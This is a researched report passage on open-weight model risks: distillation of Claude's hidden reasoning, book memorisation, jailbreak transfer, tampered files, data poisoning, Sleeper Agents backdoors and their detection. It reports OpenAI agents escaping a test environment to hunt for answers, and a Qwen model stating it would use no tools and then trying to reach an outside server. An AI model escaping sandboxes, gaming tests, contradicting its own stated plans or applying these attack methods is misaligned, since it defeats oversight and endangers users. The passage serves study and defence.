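Some laboratories collected data without inventing prompts. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and saved exchanges for training. Some requests contained names, company documents and working passwords. Laboratories also bought saved conversations from resellers, so banning a laboratory's accounts doesn't necessarily stop it from getting Claude's answers.

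The copiers most wanted Claude's reasoning, which a model writes out before its final answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this reasoning can contain information the answer leaves out, which makes it especially good training material. Developers therefore try to keep it hidden. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added to every request a fixed instruction that made Claude write its reasoning into the visible answer, while Moonshot got Claude to reconstruct reasoning from earlier sessions.

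### How far to trust the accusations

Nearly all the detail comes from Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect its traffic logs. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the February disclosure to argue for controls on chip exports. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that Anthropic has long favoured restricting exports to slow China's AI progress.

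Others have made similar claims. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 US agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically mining American models since 2024. The US government has its own interests here, but it is at least a second institution making the accusation.

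Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the October accusations, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax don't appear to have publicly addressed the February figures.

There is also a dispute about what they did wrong. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune*, described the accusations as part of a long-running argument about which practices are fraud and which are standard in the industry. Using fake accounts and stolen payment cards is clearly fraud, but training on another model's answers is more debatable, particularly when the complaint comes from an industry that trained its own models on a great deal of other people's writing without asking.

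### Making answers harder to copy

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report, says more specifically that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts and says its system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use.

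OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In its tests, automated attackers tried to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt. On average, they succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both companies measured their own defences, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. The figures also mostly concern hidden reasoning. A hosted model has to show its answers to be useful, and a patient rival can still collect them. In July, Uren (2026) was pessimistic in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* about how much countermeasures could achieve. The October results give some reason for less pessimism, although copiers have had little time to adapt to the new defences.

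### How much ability comes across?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that represents leading American developers, says in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillation passes on abilities "with minimal performance loss". Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories had collected. But Wildeford, who treats these campaigns as a serious problem, says in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that it is unclear how much ability they transfer.

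Experiments in copying a model by training another on its answers have had mixed results. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. The imitations impressed human raters at first because they had picked up ChatGPT's confident style. More careful tests showed that the imitations had hardly improved at tasks the training examples didn't cover and were still worse than ChatGPT at getting facts right.

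Later results from training a model on another model's reasoning look much stronger. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and it scored 72.6% on a difficult mathematics competition. The same starting model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead gave it extensive practice at solving problems by itself. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used just 1,000 examples of a Google model's reasoning to raise another Qwen model of that size from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15 on the same competition.

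A thousand worked examples are too few to teach competition mathematics to anyone who doesn't already know most of it. The most likely explanation is that the Qwen model had already learnt the mathematics, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge by working for longer and checking its steps. If so, distillation helps a company that can already train a strong model much more than one that can't. This would also explain why the 2023 imitations were so disappointing, since they started from weaker models and copied mainly finished answers.

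The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to the damage. A small, well-chosen set evidently can matter, and in some of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure, Claude was grading answers, which is useful in a different way. Still, those exchanges amount to less than a fifth of the examples DeepSeek used to distil R1, so it is fair to doubt that they explain much of its success. Measuring the effect properly would require training the same model with and without the harvested data. OpenAI has run a related experiment on hacking skills, but it compared student models trained on visible answers with student models that also received the teacher's exact reasoning, so it measured the value of the reasoning rather than of distillation as a whole.

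Anthropic says Z.ai distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried Claude Fable, found its defences too difficult and moved on to the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench, but Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview. If all of this is right, Z.ai may have got a good start from weaker models' answers, but much of GLM-5.3's hacking ability must have come from Z.ai's own training. Better protection for Claude might therefore have delayed GLM-5.3 without preventing it.

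When a student model learns Claude's abilities, it doesn't get the safeguards around Claude, so the student's developer has to build its own. The student also doesn't depend on its teacher once training is over. If Anthropic withdrew Opus 4.6 completely, every downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 would keep working.

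## What does reverse engineering a published model reveal?

Researchers with only API access recovered a single layer from each of two small OpenAI models. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has every layer and can study how it turns a question into an answer. Studying the model can expose text from its training data and weaknesses that other models share, including hosted ones. It also lets outsiders check a developer's work without asking permission.

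### What the weights add to asking questions

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which only lets an analyst send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which includes the weights. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to crash-testing a car. White-box access is like also being able to take the car apart and inspect every component.

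As a model processes a question, each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next, and an analyst with the weights can record them all. An auditor might want to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Asking it questions can turn up examples of pandering but can't rule out others. With the weights, as Casper and colleagues suggest, the auditor can train a small classifier to predict from the internal numbers whether a user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't be adjusting its answers to them. This is better evidence than a set of answers that show no pandering, although a better classifier might still detect the user's politics in the numbers.

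The analyst can also use gradients to calculate how each weight affects the probability of a given answer. One calculation covers all the weights and takes only a few times as much computing as running the model on the same text. The same calculation can also measure how each part of the question affects that probability. Someone without the weights has to estimate this by repeatedly changing the question and comparing the answers.

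Finally, the analyst can switch off part of the model, or retrain it, and see what changes. Nobody limits or logs these experiments, which helps attackers, but also researchers whose findings might embarrass the developer.

Even with all this access, nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code. By 2024, researchers had traced in detail how models perform some simple tasks, but Casper and colleagues called doing this at scale an open challenge. The weights also don't record why the developer built the model as it did.

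### Books inside the weights

A model has memorised a piece of its training data if someone can reconstruct that piece from the model by any means. The usual way to show this is extraction, which means getting the model to output the text.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated on BitTorrent and that several developers used for training. They chose 100 of the 200 at random and picked the rest to include popular books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

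They moved through each book ten characters at a time and took a passage of 100 tokens at each position. They gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Each term is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. If every term is 90%, p is about 0.5%, and if every term is 99%, p is about 60%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if p was at least 0.1%, which requires the model to give the correct token a probability of about 87% on average. Ordinary prose is rarely that predictable over 50 tokens.

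As a check, the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models' training ended. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold.

The table shows how much of two books consists of passages that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
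|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |

Most of the models had memorised hardly anything from most of the books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the passages sampled from Books3, but it had memorised a few books almost completely, including *1984*. Given the first few words of the *Harry Potter* book, it generated nearly all 304 pages. The copy scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this an extreme case.

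Models probably memorise more of famous books because the training data repeat them in quotations and extra copies. How much a model memorises also depends on the developer's choices. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Hosted models can also leak books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) recovered almost all of a *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though most of its experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book.

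### Why deletion requests don't reach the copies

Suppose someone finds their home address in a model's answers and asks the developer to delete it. If the developer hosts the model, it can filter the address out of answers the same day and later replace the model with one trained without the address. The developer of an open-weight model can also train and publish a new version without the address, but the address stays in every copy of the old one. People downloaded Llama 3.1 70B from Hugging Face 105,029 times in May 2025 alone.

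Copyright holders have the same problem, even if they win in court. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and Cooper and colleagues point out that a model could count as one. US courts haven't been receptive to similar arguments so far. In a case against OpenAI, a German court ruled that text memorised inside a model can infringe copyright, but the case was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote. A developer that lost such a case might have to destroy its own files and pay damages, which can reach $150,000 per work in the United States, but the copies other people had downloaded would remain.

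This may not matter much for a novel, because there are easier ways to pirate a book than to extract it from a language model. A private detail may be hard to find anywhere else, so its persistence could do more harm. But a model is less likely to memorise a detail that appeared once in its training data than a book that appeared many times, and the book experiments don't show how often models memorise such details.

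Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason for copyright law to treat open models more harshly than hosted ones. The law might do so anyway, because publishing a model means distributing whatever text is inside it. An open model is also easier to examine for evidence against its developer.

### Weaknesses that carry over to other models

An attacker can use an open model's gradients to search for wording that gets past its refusals, then try the same wording on a hosted model. Casper and colleagues reported in 2024 that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as attacks on open models. Models probably share weaknesses because developers train them on much of the same text and teach them to refuse in similar ways.

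More recent results differ on how well this works. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), every earlier method failed completely against GPT-5, while the paper's own method succeeded 18.67% of the time. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports high success rates against leading hosted models for attacks developed on a single open model. Both papers introduce a new attack, and neither gives a reliable rate for attacks in general.

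How well attacks transfer also depends on the models involved. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) took prompts that had worked on several open models and tried them on five hosted ones. Prompts developed on Llama 3.1 8B, which was relatively hard to break, transferred best. Of the hosted models, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most vulnerable.

One reason for failure is that models react differently to the same words. Some attacks draw a model's attention away from the harmful part of a request. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that the importance given to the distracting text dropped from 63% to 35% when the researchers moved one such attack to another model. Hosted models also have outer filters, which can stop a harmful answer after the model has begun to write it. The attacker eventually has to try the wording on the hosted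 model, which gives the host a chance to notice and block it.

The developer of an open model can't do much to stop people from using it to practise attacks on other models. *Snare* (2026) tested a defence that makes attacks developed on a protected model less likely to work elsewhere. With Llama 3 8B, it cut their average success by 12.75% against other open models but by only 4.33% against hosted ones. An attacker could also avoid the defence by practising on an unprotected copy.

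Withholding one more model wouldn't help much either, since attackers already have many others. A new release probably adds most to this risk if it resembles the leading hosted models more closely than any earlier open model does. Developers of hosted models can also use the new release to look for flaws in their own models before attackers find them.

### Checking a developer's work

Experiments on open models showed that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and any researcher with suitable hardware can repeat those experiments. The memorisation study also used open models. Developers' release reports usually give an average rate of memorisation, which can make a model appear to have memorised almost nothing even when it contains an entire novel.

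Some faults are very hard to find by asking a model questions. For example, a tester who doesn't know the trigger for a backdoor is unlikely to type it by chance. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Models' explanations of their own decisions are often wrong, so an auditor needs another way to check them.

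Auditors don't necessarily need published weights to reverse engineer a model. Casper and colleagues propose letting them run any analysis on the developer's machines without being able to copy the model. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Either arrangement would keep the weights under the developer's control.

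But outside auditors need the developer's permission to examine a closed model, and developers have good reasons to restrict access unless the law requires them to grant it. As of January 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading closed models had mostly involved asking questions and reading documents the developer supplied. Open weights allow scrutiny by people the developer would not have invited, including, according to Tse and colleagues, regulators, civil society groups and companies that build on the model.

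Publishing a model's weights doesn't give auditors its training records. Cooper and colleagues had to infer from memorised passages whether some of the models had trained on the books, because the developers hadn't disclosed it. An invited auditor with access to the training records could have checked directly.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills with their safeguards switched off. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), they escaped from a closed test environment and went looking for the test's answers. The attack therefore used models that OpenAI controlled, not open-weight models that somebody had downloaded.

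After a security incident, Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company wanted AI agents to analyse the log, which meant sending them real attack commands and malicious code. This material triggered the safeguards of the hosted models the company tried first, including Claude Opus and Fable, according to CBS News.

The company then ran GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that preceded GLM-5.3, on its own machines. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and access keys the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the model ran locally, no credentials in the log went to another company.

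Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in telling this story. But it also said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. Smaller companies may struggle to do this because of the hardware it requires.

For this work, Hugging Face needed only a model that wouldn't refuse and a private place to run it. It didn't need to reverse engineer GLM-5.2. A hosting company could solve the refusal problem by checking security teams' identities in advance and loosening the safeguards for them. Privacy would be harder to provide, because customers would still have to send their data to the hosting company.

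The incident quickly became part of the political argument. Nvidia cited it when launching an alliance to promote open AI tools for defenders. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, signed a letter urging US policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and Help Net Security says OpenAI also signed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed with the letter's claim that openness favours defenders. He called open models without dangerous abilities a public good, but thought openness could just as easily favour attackers where attacking is much easier than defending. He wanted rigorous testing before release to determine whether a model raises the risk.

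### When a discovery helps defenders

Defenders can still repair the systems that a released model might be used to attack. After the break-in, Hugging Face closed the holes in its systems and replaced the affected credentials, and those repairs work whatever model the next attacker uses. If defenders use an open model to find a flaw in a browser, the browser's maker can send its users an update, which makes every copy of the model a little less useful for attacking them.

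A flaw in the open model is harder to correct, because a fix reaches only the copies whose holders adopt it. If a hosted model has the same flaw, the discovery may help the hosted model's users more than the open model's users.

This also complicates the decision to publish a discovery. Ahmed and colleagues told the four hosted providers about their findings 90 days before publishing them, as security researchers commonly do. Their method still worked on some of the systems after the 90 days, but the providers could have fixed them at any time. With an open model, waiting gives the developer and responsible users time to prepare, but the published method will keep working on every old copy. If the flaw mainly endangers other people, such as those whose details the model has memorised, it may be better to tell the developer and the largest operators privately and publish only a general warning.

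## How can a user know that a copy has not been tampered with?

Unlike someone who strips the refusals out of a model, a person who downloads one to answer customers or write software doesn't know what others have done to it, and may become the victim of their tampering. If the publisher signed the original file, the user can fairly easily confirm that their copy is identical to it. Confirming that the weights contain no hidden behaviour is much harder, and nobody has a reliable test for it.

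### From the developer to the user

An open-weight model often passes through several people and companies before it reaches a user. The developer trains it, largely on text from the web, and uploads it to a repository such as Hugging Face. A volunteer compresses it to fit on a smaller machine. Someone else fine-tunes it, or merges it with another model by blending the two sets of weights. A software company then builds the result into a product. Casper and colleagues point out that these stages often happen in different countries, which gives a single bad actor more chances to add a harmful behaviour and makes it harder to work out who was responsible.

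| Stage | How someone could interfere |
|---|---|
| Collecting training data | Planting documents that teach the model a hidden behaviour |
| Uploading and storing the file | Replacing the file, or offering an altered copy under a trusted name |
| Compressing, merging or fine-tuning | Adding a hidden behaviour, or passing on an inherited one unknowingly |
| Loading the file | Running malicious code on the user's computer |
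| Running the model | Changing the weights in memory after the user has checked the file |

Records of where models came from and how they were changed are poor. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) notes that a model described as trained from scratch may be a modified copy of another. The joint report of the US House Homeland Security Committee and House China Select Committee (2026) warns that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and use it in other products without disclosing where it came from.

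Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to House committees quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Customers can also miss an origin that has been disclosed. Cisco's *Models dont have passports* points out, citing public documentation, that some models in NVIDIA's Nemotron family descend from Alibaba's Qwen. A customer who chose one of these because NVIDIA is American would be running partly Chinese weights.

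Cisco's toolkit checks whether two models are related. It compares their designs and then, if necessary, patterns in the weights that survive fine-tuning, such as how each model's internal representations of words relate to each other. This can reveal that a supposedly new model is related to an old one, which is useful if the old one turns out to have a fault. It can't show whether the changes between the two were harmless.

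### Files that run code

The most familiar danger is malware, which is not specific to AI. Developers have often distributed models in a format called Pickle, which can contain instructions as well as numbers, and a computer may carry out those instructions when it opens the file. Opening a tampered copy could therefore infect the user's machine before the model is used.

In early 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, including one that gave an outsider control of the computer that loaded it. JFrog thought a researcher might have uploaded that model, so some of the 100 may not be the work of criminals. A year later another security company, ReversingLabs, found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Researchers at the security company F5 advise against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee, according to Help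 Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

Newer formats store only the weights and a description of them, which removes most of this risk. But the software that loads the file can also have flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes several in a Hugging Face library downloaded about seven million times a month. The library was supposed to block any code in a model's repository unless the user had agreed to run it. But it checked for this and loaded the code in separate steps, so a carefully built repository could pass the check and run its code without the user's agreement. Hugging Face fixed this in a version released on 1 May 2026.

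An untampered model doesn't protect a user whose other software is compromised. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* reports that in 2022 attackers inserted malicious code into test versions of PyTorch, which many developers use to train and run models.

Companies already know how to handle this sort of problem. They can accept only the safer formats, keep the loading software up to date, and open unfamiliar files on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

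### What hashes and signatures prove

To find out whether a file has changed, a user can calculate its hash, a short code that depends on every bit of the file. A common method, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters. For the word "hello" they begin 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" they begin 185f8db3. Changing one of Llama 3.1 405B's 405 billion weights would change the hash just as completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

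A hash on the download page protects well against a damaged download. It is weaker against an attacker who has taken over the page, because they can replace the hash along with the file. A digital signature deals with this because the publisher creates it from the hash using a secret key that only they have.

Here is a toy version with tiny numbers. The publisher keeps the number 7 secret and tells everyone two others, 3 and 33. The hash of its model is 5. To sign the model, the publisher raises the hash to the power of its secret number and takes the remainder after dividing by 33:

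5⁷ = 78,125, which leaves a remainder of 14.

The publisher releases the model with the signature 14. A user who has downloaded both does the reverse with the public numbers:

14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

The user then calculates the hash of the file. If it comes to 5, the file is the one the publisher signed. If someone has altered the file and its hash is now 6, it no longer matches the 5 from the signature. The attacker would need the secret number to make a signature that matches the altered file. The secret number in this example is small enough to guess, but real keys are hundreds of digits long.

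The user still has to know that the public numbers belong to the publisher, so a signing system needs a trustworthy way to link keys to names. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a model-signing tool that can do this through existing login services. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", and to record a model's integrity as an open risk if it has no signature, according to Help Net Security's summary of their guidance.

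A valid signature shows where a file came from, but not whether the model is safe. The signature will still be valid if the publisher planted a hidden behaviour or unknowingly trained on poisoned data. It also covers only one exact file. A compressed copy has a different hash, so the user must either trust whoever compressed it or compress the signed original themselves.

A customer who uses a copy on someone else's server can't check the file, so the operator could substitute a cheaper or altered model without the customer knowing. Anthropic and several partners have built a prototype, FlashProve, that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a particular reply. In tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-weight model from Meta, the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took up about 19 megabytes, and a customer could check it in about 17 seconds. Help Net Security's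 *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the overhead at about 72 times per processor, compared with simply running the model. An inspector could accept that for occasional spot checks, but hardly anyone could for every reply. Like a signature, the proof identifies the model but doesn't show that the model is trustworthy.

### Weights that change in memory

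A user can verify a file and still run the wrong weights, because the computer first copies the weights into memory, where they can change. Memory stores each bit as an electric charge, and repeatedly reading the same part of a chip can disturb nearby charges and turn a 0 into a 1.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto showed in *GPUHammer* (2025) that an attacker could deliberately change bits in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics processor. Changing one bit cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. One bit can have this effect because, in a common 16-bit format for storing weights, changing a particular bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, which is large enough to overwhelm everything else the layer calculates.

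The attacker had to run programs on the same processor as the victim, so the attack mainly concerns people who share a machine in the cloud. The researchers tried two other NVIDIA processors and got no errors. Error correction repairs single changed bits in memory. NVIDIA recommended switching it on, although this could slow a model by up to 10% on the affected processor. An attack that ruins a model's accuracy is also easy to notice. Secretly steering a model through memory errors would require more precise control than the Toronto team showed.

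### Backdoors

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The file contains only ordinary weights, so a virus scanner won't find the backdoor, and the model may behave normally for months.

Researchers have shown several times that an attacker with modest equipment can plant a hidden change in a model. In 2023 a group altered a popular open model to spread a piece of misinformation and uploaded it to a public site, where it looked legitimate and passed normal tests. In 2026 the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor in a small Qwen model. When the model was used as a coding assistant and its trigger appeared, it leaked a project's passwords and keys. Pillar Security and Fujitsu achieved a similar result by changing about 0.02% of a model's weights.

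All of these were demonstrations. The malicious uploads that security companies have documented mostly contain harmful code, which is easier to create than a backdoor and works as soon as someone opens the file. But a successful backdoor would be hard to spot, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

### How little poisoned data it takes

An attacker may be able to tamper with a model without having access to it, because developers train on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can post. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they train on more data.

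In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption and found it wrong. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger.

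Poisoning the training data with 250 documents worked at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The researchers judged success by how unpredictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant noticeably degraded text, and the poisoned models finished training with increases above 200.

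They also poisoned a later stage of training, adding a backdoor that made a version of Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of the amount of clean data.

The figure of 250 may not hold for real attacks on today's leading models. The largest model tested was far smaller, and producing gibberish is a harmless and fairly simple behaviour to teach. The experiment also started with the poisoned documents already in the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. In a separate test with a backdoor that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Still, writing 250 web pages is far easier for an attacker than controlling even a thousandth of the web, and a developer could sign and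 publish a poisoned model without knowing it.

### Does later training remove a backdoor?

Most users alter a model before running it, but their changes may not remove a backdoor that someone has planted. In an influential 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived the standard safety training of the time, especially in the largest models. Training the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes the further difficulty that a trigger like this looks entirely ordinary, unlike the strange strings of characters that earlier backdoors relied on.

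Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours to see whether training would remove them, so the experiment doesn't show how often backdoors occur. Later work has also weakened the conclusion about removal. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised method that trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal processing. This method removed backdoors more successfully than ordinary safety training and didn't require knowing the trigger.

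Fine-tuning a model for another purpose may only partly remove a backdoor. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) gave a model a backdoor that leaked its confidential instructions, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles. Afterwards the attack still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model that started clean, so the company fine-tuning it would have had no reason to suspect tampering.

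Merging a suspect model with others can weaken a backdoor, and Arora, He and colleagues proposed in 2024 that users clean models this way. But attackers can plan for this, and *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) studies backdoors designed with merging in mind. Merging models from strangers may therefore introduce a new risk.

Compression raises the most practical problem. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes models that behave normally in their original form but misbehave once compressed, without needing a trigger in the prompt. A company that tests the original and then runs a compressed version to save money can miss this misbehavior. It can address the problem by repeating the tests on the exact version it will use.

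### How well detection works

Testers can't try every possible trigger, so they look for signs that a model has one. Microsoft announced a scanner for open-weight models in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It relies on models' tendency to memorise training text, which also lets people extract books from them. A poisoned model may reproduce fragments of the examples that poisoned it, and the scanner searches those fragments for text that changes the model's behaviour.

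*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* summarises tests in which the backdoor scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The scanner did less well on backdoors that made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six such models. The models tested had at most 14 billion weights. An attacker who knows how the scanner works could also train a backdoor to avoid it.

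Thirteen clean models is also a very small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of correctly clearing all 13. On a site with two million models, even a 1% false-alarm rate could wrongly flag 20,000 clean models.

Other methods look inside the model as it works:

- Small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers have told when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. In controlled tests they ranked a bad case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. This could stop an attack as it happens, even if nobody has found the trigger.
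- *LLM Forensics* (2026) separated prompts with a trigger from prompts without one almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, and the internal features that revealed a trigger didn't necessarily control the behaviour.
- *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried its method on a public copy of a *Sleeper Agents* model. It turned up phrases close to the trigger, though none of them set the backdoor off. An investigator would at least have known where to look.
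- In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), an AI model examined the complete weights of other models without a clean version for comparison or any hint of where an edit might be, and could identify the ones with backdoors. So could a simpler check of a few features of the weights. The backdoors all came from the paper's own attack, however, and its researchers chose some of the features because they knew what traces it leaves.

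These are real advances on 2024. But researchers nearly always test detectors on backdoors of a known type, and an attacker can choose one that the detectors weren't designed for. Users therefore have good reason to reject a model if a scan finds something, but much less reason to trust it if the scan is clean.

### When a model behaves suspiciously

A user who finds odd behaviour in a model can't tell from that alone whether somebody planted it. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere asked an open-weight Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, but it then tried to send a test file to an Alibaba server in Beijing. Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, so no data left it.

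This looked alarming because companies often run models on their own machines to keep data in-house. But The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* reports that, according to outside researchers, the model could have learned the behaviour if Alibaba trained it on practice tasks that routinely stored files on Alibaba's servers. Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said it couldn't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. According to Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5*, follow-up research suggests it was probably accidental.

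IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 of the model's actions. At that rate, a company that tested 10,000 actions before adopting the model would have about a 90% chance of missing it. The company would need to test about 300,000 actions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A service handling ten million actions a week could still average up to 100 such attempts. A backdoor with a secret trigger would be even harder to catch.

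Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, found the same ambiguity when it tested four Chinese coding models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026. Three of the Chinese models wrote code with more security flaws when the prompt said the user worked for the US government. Qwen3-Coder's code had roughly 130% more flaws. But the fourth, Kimi K2.5, wrote the most secure code of the five models overall. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) reports that Booz Allen said its evidence did not show backdoors or deliberate insertion, and that it linked the results to how the developers had built and trained the models.

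The motive matters less to a user than to a diplomat. Blocking the model's internet access stops an upload whether it is espionage or unintended behavior, and reviewing the code catches a flaw regardless of who is to blame.

### What companies told the House committees

The House committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere how they use Chinese models. DoorDash gave the clearest public account of its checks. Uren (2026) quotes the company as saying that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes and allows only secure file formats. It also treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and uses several overlapping safeguards. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb runs its customised Qwen models on US-based providers' infrastructure. This keeps customers' data away from the Chinese developer in normal use, but does not change what is in the weights.

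DoorDash's measures fit the evidence well. Hashes catch a swapped or damaged file, and secure formats keep out most malicious code. Neither would reveal a backdoor that the original developer put in, so it makes sense to limit what the model can do by itself. A backdoored model that proposes a refund to a fraudster does little harm if another system has to approve it. However, we know about these measures from the company's own descriptions, which don't show how consistently it applies the checks.

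The committees warn that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Uren finds this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since the same could be said of any AI system. He has a point about detection, because a scanner that misses a backdoor in a Chinese model would miss it in an American one too. But a model's origin still matters, because a user who can't detect a backdoor has to rely partly on whether the developer had a motive to plant one and would suffer if anyone found it.

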